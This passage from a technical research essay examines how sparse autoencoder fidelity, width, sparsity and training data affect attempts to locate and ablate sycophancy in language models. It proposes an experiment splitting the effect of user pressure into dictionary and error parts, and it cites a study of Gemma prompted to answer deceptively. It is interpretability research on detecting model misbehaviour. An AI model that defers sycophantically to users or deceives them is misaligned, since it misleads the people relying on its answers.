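A larger dictionary has room for rarer features, but coverage grows slowly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) notes that Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. It also cites a test in which running GPT-4 on the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

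Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for giving in to false claims, while a larger one has four separate latents for false claims about arithmetic, history, geography and medicine. The four directions differ slightly, so the larger dictionary fits the activations better. Ablating the single latent affects every question, but ablating one of the four affects only a quarter of them if the subjects are equally common. A researcher who ablates only the top-ranked latent would see a weaker effect in the larger dictionary, even though its reconstruction is better.

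In the most relevant causal result, Marks and colleagues observed that error nodes carried a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs seemed better. The latents of better SAEs may therefore capture some of the cause of a behaviour that worse SAEs leave in the error. That would help with sycophancy only if the cause ended up in a few latents that a researcher could find.

### How many latents should fire

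The easiest way to raise the FVE is to let more latents fire on each token, as in the informal Pythia experiments. Changing L0 affects both the balance between fidelity and sparsity and which directions the SAE learns.

When L0 is too low, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing features that occur together. For example, suppose feature A means the user sounds sure of themselves and feature B means the model is about to defer. The two features are at right angles, and both have strength 1. 40 per cent of tokens contain only A, 40 per cent contain only B and 20 per cent contain both. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token.

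If the latents point exactly along A and B, the average squared error is 0.2, all of it from tokens with both features. If the first latent tilts 22.5° from A towards B, the error falls to 0.117. The tilted dictionary is incorrect but has the better reconstruction, so training will favour it.

The tilt also makes the edits inaccurate. On a token with both features, ablating the tilted latent leaves half of B in place. On a token with only A, it pushes B from 0 to −0.35, although the model wasn't going to defer. Allowing two latents per token would remove the problem, because the true directions would then give no error.

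When L0 is too high, almost any dictionary can reconstruct activations well. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and the SAE has 8,192 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each coordinate axis. At most 4,096 latents fire at once, and together they reconstruct every activation perfectly. Any rotated set of axes would also reconstruct them perfectly, so an FVE of 100 per cent does not show which directions the model uses.

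*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. It compares interpretability scores with AxBench steering scores for 90 SAEs, which cover three models, five SAE designs and a range of L0 values. The interpretability score is based on how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict where the latent fires. Neither score measures reconstruction, so the study is only indirect evidence about fidelity.

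Wang and colleagues measured agreement between interpretability and steering scores with Kendall's tau, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Tau was 0.30 overall, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65 per cent of the time. The table shows how tau varied with L0.

| Approximate L0 | Kendall's tau | Chance that the more interpretable SAE steers better |
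|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each level had only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly larger than chance would produce. The pattern is what one would expect if labels mean less in dense codes, but the individual figures are too noisy to identify a best L0.

The choice of latents mattered more. When Wang and colleagues kept only the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the average steering score at least doubled in all three models (from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, for example). The SAEs were the same, so the gain can't come from better reconstruction. Some of it probably arose because they tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

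They also report no relation between interpretability and the size of this gain (tau = −0.07), and conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective latents. That conclusion is too strong, because interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection even with a tau near zero. They measured the gain as a percentage of the SAE's original score, so an SAE that steered well to begin with had less room to improve.

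### Better-matched training text

A dictionary can also improve without growing if its training text matches the text it will be used on. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance. They also recovered more of the model's loss.

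A linear map from the activation also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, so a larger share of the medical SAEs' error was nonlinear. By the reasoning of Engels and colleagues, this is expected if the medical SAEs learned linear features that Gemma Scope missed. The total error was smaller, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the nonlinear part also shrank. It reports a higher nonlinear FVU in the results but describes the nonlinear remainder as smaller.

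The text was unusually easy to reconstruct. About 183,000 of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues formatted every example the same way so that the SAE would need fewer latents to represent layout. An SAE trained on varied conversations might gain less.

The paper reports no causal result alongside these gains. Its discussion claims that steering became more precise and effective, but the paper describes no steering experiment and gives no steering scores. It lists testing whether the latents help to find causal circuits as future work.

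The best causal evidence for training SAEs on matched text is still the refusal comparison on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, where the SAE trained on chat had the more effective latent. Goodfire likewise says in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* that a large set of chat conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications, but it gives no figures. For sycophancy, the natural next step would be to train an SAE on conversations in which users push back against correct answers.

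### More text, and SAEBench

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* allows a more direct comparison of fidelity with causal scores, because it puts the same SAE designs through SAEBench at several amounts of training data. SAEBench is a public set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues assembled in 2025. Four of the tests edit latents:

- Spurious correlation removal ablates latents tied to a misleading cue and checks whether a classifier stops relying on the cue.
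- Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.
- RAVEL tries to change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes.
- Unlearning suppresses the latents for a subject and checks that the model loses knowledge of that subject only.

None of these scores rose steadily with more data. The table shows results for one of the SAEs, a ReLU design with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The paper compares random sampling of training activations with farthest-point sampling, which keeps the activations that differ most from those already chosen.

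| Training tokens | Choice of activations | Loss recovered | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Random | 0.993 | 0.657 |
| 5 million | Farthest-point | 0.985 | 0.639 |
| 50 million | Random | 0.995 | 0.656 |
| 50 million | Farthest-point | 0.993 | 0.625 |
| 500 million | All | 0.995 | 0.641 |

With random sampling, going from 5 million to 500 million tokens slightly improved loss recovered but slightly lowered the RAVEL score. Between sampling methods, however, the two measures improved together, with random sampling scoring better than farthest-point sampling on both. Farthest-point sampling favours unusually long activations (their average length was 29 per cent above normal at 5 million tokens), so the SAE trained on an unrepresentative sample of the model's activations. Good reconstruction and good edits may both depend on training with representative activations, without one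 causing the other.

These SAEs were also very dense, with about 1,200 to 1,400 active latents per token in a 2,304-dimensional space, so the comparison might have a different result at a lower L0.

Extra data had a much clearer effect on whether an SAE found the same latents as the version trained on 500 million tokens. For another design, BatchTopK, a latent counted as recovered only if its encoder and decoder both matched the same latent in the larger run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The share recovered rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. A researcher who ablates a "sycophancy latent" from a lightly trained SAE may therefore be testing a direction that a longer training run wouldn't reproduce, even if the two SAEs score nearly the same on loss recovered.

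### Training on what the model does with the activation

Squared error ignores how later layers use the activation, so an obvious remedy is to put the model's output into the training objective. End-to-end SAEs do this. In simplified form, their loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta\, D(P \,\Vert\, Q) + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the model's next-token probabilities with the original activation and with the reconstruction, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. An error that changes the output now costs more than an equally large error that doesn't. The method is expensive because every training step has to run the rest of the language model. According to Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, a short fine-tune with both terms at the end of ordinary training recovers much of the benefit for less.

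End-to-end training should help the SAE keep a low-variance direction that controls sycophancy, but only if that direction affects the model's predictions often enough in the training text. The KL term is an average over tokens, so, like delta loss, it gives little weight to rare behaviours. The training text therefore still needs to include cases where the model decides whether to defer.

The causal evidence so far is discouraging. Lee and Heimersheim found that individual latents of end-to-end SAEs had no stronger effects than those of ordinary SAEs.

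Deshpande has proposed a different objective, which tries to preserve what linear probes can read from the activations. Let $X$ be a table of $n$ activations, one per row. For any list of labels $y$, a probe fitted to $X$ by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights) makes the predictions $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top$$

A second probe fitted to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$ predicts $K_{\hat{X}}\, y$. SAE training penalizes both the squared error and the difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$. Since these matrices don't depend on $y$, the objective covers every possible set of labels.

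Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small and one pair on Pythia 160M. Each pair has one ordinary SAE and one decoder-preserving SAE. In one test, the model chooses between two names to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

| Test | Decoder-preserving SAE compared with its ordinary pair |
|---|---|
| Difference between probe predictions, GPT-2 | 10.6 to 11.4% smaller |
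| Squared error, GPT-2 | 0.1 to 0.3% smaller |
| KL divergence on web text, GPT-2 | 1.0 to 2.6% smaller |
| Accuracy at choosing the right name, GPT-2 | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |
| AUROC of probes limited to five latents, Pythia | 0.004 lower |

Two SAEs with almost the same reconstruction error can preserve noticeably different information. However, the new SAE hurt performance on the naming task more, and its information was no easier to find in a few latents. A new probe can adapt to changes in the reconstruction, while the model's later layers are fixed. Deshpande leaves causal interventions to future work.

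The most promising version for sycophancy gives some labels more weight than others. In a simplified problem with no sparsity, where the reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions, Deshpande shows that dropping a direction with squared strength $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error but only

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the probe objective. Take two directions with $\sigma^2$ equal to 100 and 2, and let $n\lambda$ be 1. Squared error makes the first 50 times as costly to drop, while the probe objective makes it only 2.2 times as costly. The weaker direction still loses when all labels count equally. But if it carried the signal for sycophancy, a weight of more than 2.2 on labels for sycophancy would be enough to keep it.

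On artificial sparse data, weighting a chosen family of labels cut the difference in probe predictions for that family by 25 per cent without visibly worsening reconstruction. Even if this also worked for sycophancy, it would preserve a direction that a probe can detect, and that direction might not affect the model's answer.

### Better inference of the code

The last option is to keep the dictionary but choose better which latents are active and how strongly. In the tests described earlier, this barely improved reconstruction in Gemma 2 but greatly improved it in a toy network.

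More accurate strengths should make ablation more complete. Suppose a single latent causes a score difference of 3, which makes a model agree with the user 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the latent's encoder strength needs to be raised by 22.5 per cent, the average correction in the toy network. Ablating the latent at the encoder's strength would reduce agreement to 63 per cent, while using the corrected strength would reduce it to 50 per cent.

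A better choice of latents could matter more. Deshpande cites an SAE whose encoder builds the reconstruction in steps, basing each step on what is still missing. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), such an encoder would reconstruct the activation (4, 3) exactly with the second direction and never use the first. These are reasons to expect cleaner edits, but neither the toy network nor the Gemma measurements involved a behaviour like sycophancy.

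### When poor reconstruction does predict failure

The most direct evidence that reconstruction matters for steering comes from images. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steered CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its activation with those of text captions. Their method multiplies all of the image's active latents by a factor $\gamma$, decodes the change and adds $\lambda$ times the result to the original activation. In the notation used earlier, with $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the activation becomes

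$$x + \alpha(x - c) - \alpha e$$

The middle term exaggerates what is distinctive about this image by pushing the activation away from $c$, which is close to the average image. The last term is reconstruction error that the edit adds as a side effect. If $c$ is the average activation, the length of this unwanted term divided by the length of the intended push is $\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}$.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three sets of images together and steered with it on each set.

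| Images | FVU | Unwanted term relative to intended push | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.21 | 0.46 | +3.6 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.44 | 0.66 | +3.1 points |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 1.93 | 1.39 | −3.0 points |

Steering helped where reconstruction was reasonable and did harm where the reconstruction error was larger than the change steering was meant to make. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore suggest checking each image's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and not steering if it is too high. SAEs trained separately on each kind of image improved accuracy on all three sets and on six others.

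This check was less reliable on the six other sets with the shared SAE. It correctly blocked nearly all steering on aircraft photographs, where steering would have lowered accuracy from 24.9 to 18.6 per cent. But at the same threshold it also blocked steering on at least 94 per cent of the images in three sets where steering every image would have slightly raised accuracy. On satellite images, the strictest threshold allowed 54 per cent of the edits and produced lower accuracy than steering every image, so it must have blocked some of the helpful edits.

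One reported figure can't be right. With the loosest threshold, the check blocked only 0.7 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet images, which could lower accuracy by at most 0.7 points, yet the reported accuracy was 1.1 points below that of steering every image. The main comparison between the three sets doesn't depend on this figure.

Besides reconstruction, the choice of which latents to amplify also limited accuracy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues chose latents using the true labels of similar images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 21.4 points with one version of CLIP, compared with 4.1 points when they amplified all active latents. A dense direction built from the same labelled images gave a gain of 20.2 points, so most of the improvement came from the labels. Still, the SAE had useful latents that amplifying all active latents did not single out.

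These findings apply only partly to language models. Amplifying every active latent puts the reconstruction error into the edit, but changing one latent and adding the error back does not, regardless of the FVU. CLIP's final activation is also compared directly with captions, while a language model has many later layers that can respond to an edit in complicated ways.

An FVU above 1 is a good reason to distrust an SAE in a language model too. The image results give much less reason to think that a sycophancy edit will work better with an SAE whose FVU is 0.12 than with one whose FVU is 0.35.

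### A basis with no reconstruction error

A language model already has one set of components that reconstructs perfectly. The feed-forward block in each layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a value $a_j$ and writes that amount of a fixed direction $w_j$ into the residual stream. The block's output is exactly

$$y = b + \sum_j a_j w_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but with nothing left over. Interpretability researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

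On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that cats' faces and car fronts share. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes him explaining that other mixed neurons begin with one concept and grow related offshoots. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself".

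In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

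For a sample of 500, random sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" adds much more uncertainty because it allows for offshoots. Mowshowitz also warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent, since they come from different models and use different standards.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to the definition. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and says several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something different when it fires with a neuron for socks.

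Nanda's second objection matters more for sycophancy. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, deferring to a user could depend on a combination of hundreds of them, and the perfect reconstruction wouldn't identify the combination. Cammarata seems to expect something similar for deception, which he treats as a useful starting label for a behaviour made of finer building blocks. He argues that researchers should map the whole network first and look for such behaviours afterwards.

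Cammarata's percentages are estimates of how many neurons have a recognisable meaning. They don't come from editing neurons to change sycophancy or a similar behaviour, and no such test seems to have appeared yet. He calls the audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

The nearest existing tests use attention heads, which are also parts of the model and so need no dictionary. Ablating a few heads worked in Llama 3.1 8B but had no clear effect in Pandey's test on Llama 3.3 70B. Reconstruction error can't have caused that failure, because the test didn't use reconstruction.

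## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that a model will still agree with the user after a researcher ablates a few sycophancy latents, so repeating the experiment with other latents would do little to tell them apart. It would help more to measure how much of the effect of user pressure lies in the reconstruction and how much in the error before looking for latents. The design proposed below would do this. Most of its steps come from published studies, but the combination of steps and the predictions do not, and the numbers are invented.

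### Splitting the effect of pressure

The design needs pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user applies pressure. One might read "I'm sure that 18 − 12 is 5. What is 18 − 12?" and the other "Someone wrote that 18 − 12 is 5. What is 18 − 12?" Both mention the wrong answer, so merely seeing the number can't explain a difference. Let $x_p$ be the activation under pressure and $x_n$ the neutral one, at the same layer and at the token where the answer begins. Then

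$$x_p - x_n = (\hat{x}_p - \hat{x}_n) + (e_p - e_n)$$

The first bracket is the dictionary part of the difference and the second is the error part. The researcher runs the neutral prompt with nothing added, with the dictionary part added, with the error part added, and with both added, and records how often the model gives the wrong answer in each case.

Adding both parts turns $x_n$ into $x_p$, so the fourth run is ordinary activation patching. The first run patches nothing and serves as a check on the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a patching study of why models use words they have been told to avoid, did the same check and found that patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly.

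An SAE trained on ordinary activations has to encode the two activations separately, because of the bias problem that Mayne and colleagues found with difference vectors. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on steering vectors, with no bias in the decoder, so difference vectors are its normal input.

Encoding separately can make the dictionary part much larger than the actual change in the activation. Suppose a latent stays at zero until its input reaches 1, and pressure raises the input from 0.9 to 1.1. The activation moves by 0.2 along the latent's direction, but the reconstruction jumps from 0 to 1.1 and the error drops from 0.9 to 0. Adding the dictionary part alone would therefore push more than five times as far as the pressure did. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a related problem in a study of verb agreement,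 where patching in new latent values with the old error leaves out a change in the error that would have cancelled part of the effect. If the error part lowers agreement with the user while the dictionary part raises it by more than the full 40 points in the example below, such cancellation is a likely reason.

The lengths of the two parts are a poor guide to their effects, although comparing lengths would be quicker. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) studies persona vectors for steering sycophancy. The component along a targeted sycophancy direction has less than 0.17 of each vector's length, but the paper warns that such a small component can still have a large influence.

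Gradient-based estimates of effects can also be misleading, so the effects have to be measured by running the model. *ScopeSAE* splits its SAE's error into a component along the prediction's gradient and one perpendicular to it, then adds each back to the reconstruction. To a first approximation, the perpendicular component should have no effect, but adding it raised the loss by 0.33.

### A hypothetical result

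The agreement rates in this table are invented.

| Added to the neutral run | Resulting activation | Agreement with the wrong answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\hat{x}_n + e_n$ | 10% | |
| Dictionary part | $\hat{x}_p + e_n$ | 16% | +6 points |
| Error part | $\hat{x}_n + e_p$ | 41% | +31 points |
| Both | $\hat{x}_p + e_p$ | 50% | +40 points |

The two separate effects add up to 37 of the 40 points, and the remaining 3 are their interaction. The dictionary part accounts for 6 to 9 points and the error part for 31 to 34, depending on how the interaction is assigned. Either way, editing the latents that pressure changes would leave most of the effect in place.

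A 3-point interaction doesn't mean much by itself. On the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the dictionary part adds 0.54, the error part adds 1.83 and the two together add 2.20, slightly less than their sum, so the interaction is slightly negative. Only a large interaction with the same sign on both scales is worth interpreting. If the dictionary part alone gave 38 points, the error part alone gave 37 and both together gave 40, the interaction would be −35, which would suggest that each part contains a copy of the same signal. If each alone gave 2 points and both together gave 40, the later layers would seem to need both.

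*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to parts of a model, measuring what fraction of the difference between two runs each patch recovers. Patching only the connection that bypasses attention recovered 0.469 of the difference. That connection and one attention layer together accounted for all of it.

The error part also needs a control, because adding any large enough vector might disturb the answer. A suitable control is the difference between the errors of two neutral prompts, rescaled to the length of the error part. If adding that difference also raised agreement by about 31 points, the error part's effect would come from general disruption, not from information about pressure.

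The layer also matters, because a split made after the model has settled on its answer could measure how well the SAE reconstructs that answer. Chen and colleagues found that this happens from layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B. It would be safer to repeat the four runs at several layers before the model settles but after the user's opinion has reached the final token.

### Counting the latents

The dictionary part is itself a sum over latents:

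$$\hat{x}_p - \hat{x}_n = \sum_i \left[f_i(x_p) - f_i(x_n)\right] d_i$$

A researcher can add each term to the neutral run on its own to measure each latent's effect. This avoids choosing latents by how strongly they fire, and includes latents that pressure suppresses. For a large dictionary, the researcher can use the gradient to shortlist latents. The researcher then adds the terms in order of effect and counts how many are needed to recover 80 per cent of the dictionary part, which is 4.8 of the 6 points in the example.

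The closest published precedent for this step is an experiment on lying. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements deceptively, answering True or False. They ranked the latents at layer 20 by how closely their directions matched a truth probe and, separately, by the gradient of the answer. Across five runs with 23 latents per group, ablating latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 10.5 per cent of answers, compared with 5.9 per cent for latents that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random latents.

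When Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5 per cent, with 28 latents per group. The ranking still helped, but the smaller gap is a good reason to choose and count latents on different questions.

In their experiment, the effect grew as more latents were included, up to about 96, and then shrank because lower-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way. The effect on sycophancy could similarly pass 80 per cent with 20 latents, overshoot and come back down, so plotting the effect against the number of latents is more informative than reporting one number.

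Tiwari and colleagues counted a result only if the model still answered True or False, but this didn't ensure that its answers improved. Of 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from True to False, and accuracy never exceeded 40 per cent. A sycophancy experiment should likewise record whether any shift away from the user's answer goes to the correct one.

### Repeating the test as fidelity rises

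One dictionary can't show whether an effect in the error comes from a missing feature, so the next step is to repeat the split and the count on a series of dictionaries with increasing FVE. Widening the dictionary or training it on better-matched text could raise the FVE. L0 should stay fixed, because allowing more latents per token raises the FVE and may also raise the count, even if the model's own features are the same.

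*From States to Dynamics* (2026) trained eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. At each type's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so the study averaged the L0 of each type's best configuration to get a target of about 219, then picked the version of each type closest to that target. With L0 matched this way, the score for reconstructing the board from labelled latents still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

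Each fidelity level in the series also needs several dictionaries trained with different random seeds. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries with the same steering experiment. With width and sparsity fixed, changing the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. All 15 beat a random direction, but 13 did worse than a difference-of-means direction. If seeds matter as much in language models, a trend found with only one dictionary per fidelity level could be due to chance.

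Differences in edit strength could also create false trends. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports that the way researchers match strength can change which interventions appear to agree. Setting each latent's edit to its actual change under pressure avoids an arbitrary multiplier, but the combined edit may still be longer in one dictionary than in another. Comparing results with the edits at their original lengths and at a common length would show whether this difference affects the trend.

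The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Low-fidelity dictionary | As fidelity rises | Latents needed for 80% of the dictionary part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Most of the effect is in the error | The effect moves into the dictionary part | Few, once the effect has moved |
| Distributed cause | The effect may be in either part | It moves into the dictionary part or stays in the error | Many at every level |
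| Faulty test | A large effect is already in the dictionary part | Little changes | Few from the start |

For example, suppose the best dictionary's share rises from 6 to 33 of the 40 points, and three latents account for 27 of those 33. That would be good evidence that the weaker dictionaries lacked a feature. If it took 150 latents to account for the same 27 points, a distributed cause would be more likely. If three latents in the first dictionary had accounted for most of the 40 points, the earlier edits must have used the wrong latents or changed them badly.

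If the effect stays in the error for every dictionary in the series, the result is ambiguous, because all of them might lack the same feature. A single dense direction in the error that reproduces the effect wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, since one direction can combine many features.

The researcher should also decide before the experiment how many latents count as "few". Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a causal claim about a feature needs predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and note that several features can appear to drive the same behaviour. A preset limit of ten latents would at least make the missing-feature explanation falsifiable.

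### Checking the method on a known task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides a way to test SAEs on tasks where researchers already know which properties matter. Its main example is the task from Deshpande's tests, in which GPT-2 small ends a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced the model's answer to three properties: the name to predict, the repeated name and the order of the two.

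For each value of a property, such as "the repeated name is John", Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors form a supervised dictionary in which every prompt has exactly three active entries. They computed the dictionary from 20,000 prompts and checked it on another 5,000.

Their necessity test is close to the run with the error part. It replaces each activation $x$ with the average activation plus that prompt's own error, $\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. If the error contains nothing useful, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. Basic SAEs trained on prompts from the task did well on this test and on a matching test that used only the reconstruction, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

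A supervised dictionary for sycophancy could have vectors for the answer the user proposes, whether the user endorses it, and how confident the user sounds. If these vectors reproduced most of the 40 points and the SAE's latents didn't, the layer would contain usable directions that the SAE had missed or divided up. Makelov and colleagues saw something like this in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Supervised vectors could change which animal or sport the model favoured, but changing up to eight latents did not have the full effect, even though the SAEs explained the variance well.

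A supervised vector, like any dense direction, may combine many features. Researchers also have to choose the properties in advance, which is harder for open conversation than for templated sentences.

The same study contains a case of missing features. One attention head in GPT-2 uses both the name to predict and the repeated name, and removing either signal has about the same effect on the answer. Yet with the best sparsity setting, SAEs had a matching latent for 81 to 85 per cent of the names to predict and only 5 to 10 per cent of the repeated names. Making the dictionary eight times larger raised the share for repeated names from 5 to 10 per cent. The signal for the repeated name was slightly weaker, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially weakened the other signal, more latents for repeated names appeared. A series of wider dictionaries could therefore miss a sycophancy feature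 because the same activations contain a stronger signal.

### Splitting and redundancy

The number of latents can be high even when the model uses one feature. Makelov and colleagues found that their SAEs split the order of the two names, a property with only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. In a toy model, they showed that an SAE can reach a lower training loss by splitting a property like this than by using one latent per value, even with unlimited data.

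Counting the latents needed to recover most of the effect on each question, as well as on average, would help to detect splitting. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the questions and carry the whole effect there. Recovering 80 per cent of the average effect would take eight latents, but each question would need only one. If ten equally strong features all contributed to every question, both counts would be eight. Latents split from one feature should also have similar decoder directions, and adding their shared direction to every question should work about as well as adding the separate latents.

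Redundancy causes the opposite problem, in which inserting a few latents may be enough to produce agreement even though removing them changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in general, neither effect limits the size of the other. In its simplified model, inserting a component has an effect of $\beta\delta$ and removing it has an effect of $\beta\alpha$, where $\beta$ is the component's influence on the output, $\delta$ is the difference in its strength between the two prompts, and $\alpha$ is its strength in the prompt being edited. A component with a strength of 10 on one prompt and 11 on the other therefore has a small insertion effect and a large removal effect.

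The four runs should therefore have counterparts that start from the pressured prompt and subtract each part. Subtracting the error part from $x_p$ gives $\hat{x}_p + e_n$, the same vector as adding the dictionary part to $x_n$. But the surrounding text differs, and in the pressured run later layers can still get information about the user's insistence from earlier tokens. If this vector produces little agreement in the neutral run and a lot in the pressured run, the model is probably getting the signal from somewhere other than this vector.

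Researchers can also check whether the signal remains in the activations after the edit. Jain and colleagues tested this for their three styles of sycophancy by applying a probe to the part of the activations outside the directions they had found. The probe's recall for the ingratiating style was only 0.29 at layer 18, the lowest of the three, so most of the readable signal for that style lay inside those directions. However, a probe can miss a signal that later layers use or detect one that they don't use.

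### Random dictionaries and sample size

Because of Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random SAEs, the experiment should also include random dictionaries with the same L0 and FVE as the trained ones. If the random dictionaries recover the effect with equally few latents, the small number of latents is no evidence that the trained latents match features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses a similar control in a task that involves matching symbols and terms. Its random dictionary has the same 131,072 latents as the SAE, with about as many active. The study set its criterion beforehand, requiring the SAE to win clearly on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The SAE won 16 of 17, but the study didn't match FVE or test causal effects. Matching FVE is difficult because a random dictionary usually reconstructs worse at the same L0. A much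 wider random dictionary, or a partly trained one, might come close enough.

The number of questions also limits what the experiment can show. The dictionary part in the example was only 6 points. If each run gives a yes-or-no result and the runs vary independently, 50 questions would leave a 95 per cent margin of about 13 points either way on that estimate. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 3 points for the dictionary part and 5 for the interaction. Distinguishing a 3-point interaction from zero would take roughly 3,000 questions. Using the same questions in every run and recording probabilities instead of yes or no should reduce these numbers.

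### What a certificate of fidelity adds

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a more formal check on whether an SAE preserves a model's predictions. They first collect every latent that is active on a calibration text. On new text, they then use the bound

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

where $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss and $R(h)$ is its loss when it runs on reconstructions limited to the collected latents. The average change in loss from ordinary reconstruction is $\epsilon$, the share of new texts that need an uncollected latent is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The certificate adds an allowance for sampling error and counts as informative if the total is below the loss of a model that guesses every token uniformly.

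For Llama 3 8B, that threshold is about 17 bits per token, while the model's own loss is about 5.3. The result depends heavily on the layer.

| Layer of the SAE | Loss with the reconstruction, in bits | Most likely token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% |

Layer 20 passed, with an informative certificate from 450,000 text samples, even though the reconstruction changed the model's most likely token almost two-thirds of the time. Passing is therefore a weak guarantee, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say it doesn't cover causal claims about latents. Layers 12 and 16 couldn't pass with any number of samples. The set-up may have caused part of the damage, because it kept only the 64 largest latents even for SAEs designed to work differently. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small.

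These figures are a good reason to keep an error term in all four runs, since removing it at layers like these could change the answer regardless of pressure. The method could also work with the rate of agreement instead of loss, which would test whether the reconstruction preserves sycophancy. Agreement only ranges from 0 to 1, so the allowance for sampling error would be much smaller.

### Models with planted sycophancy

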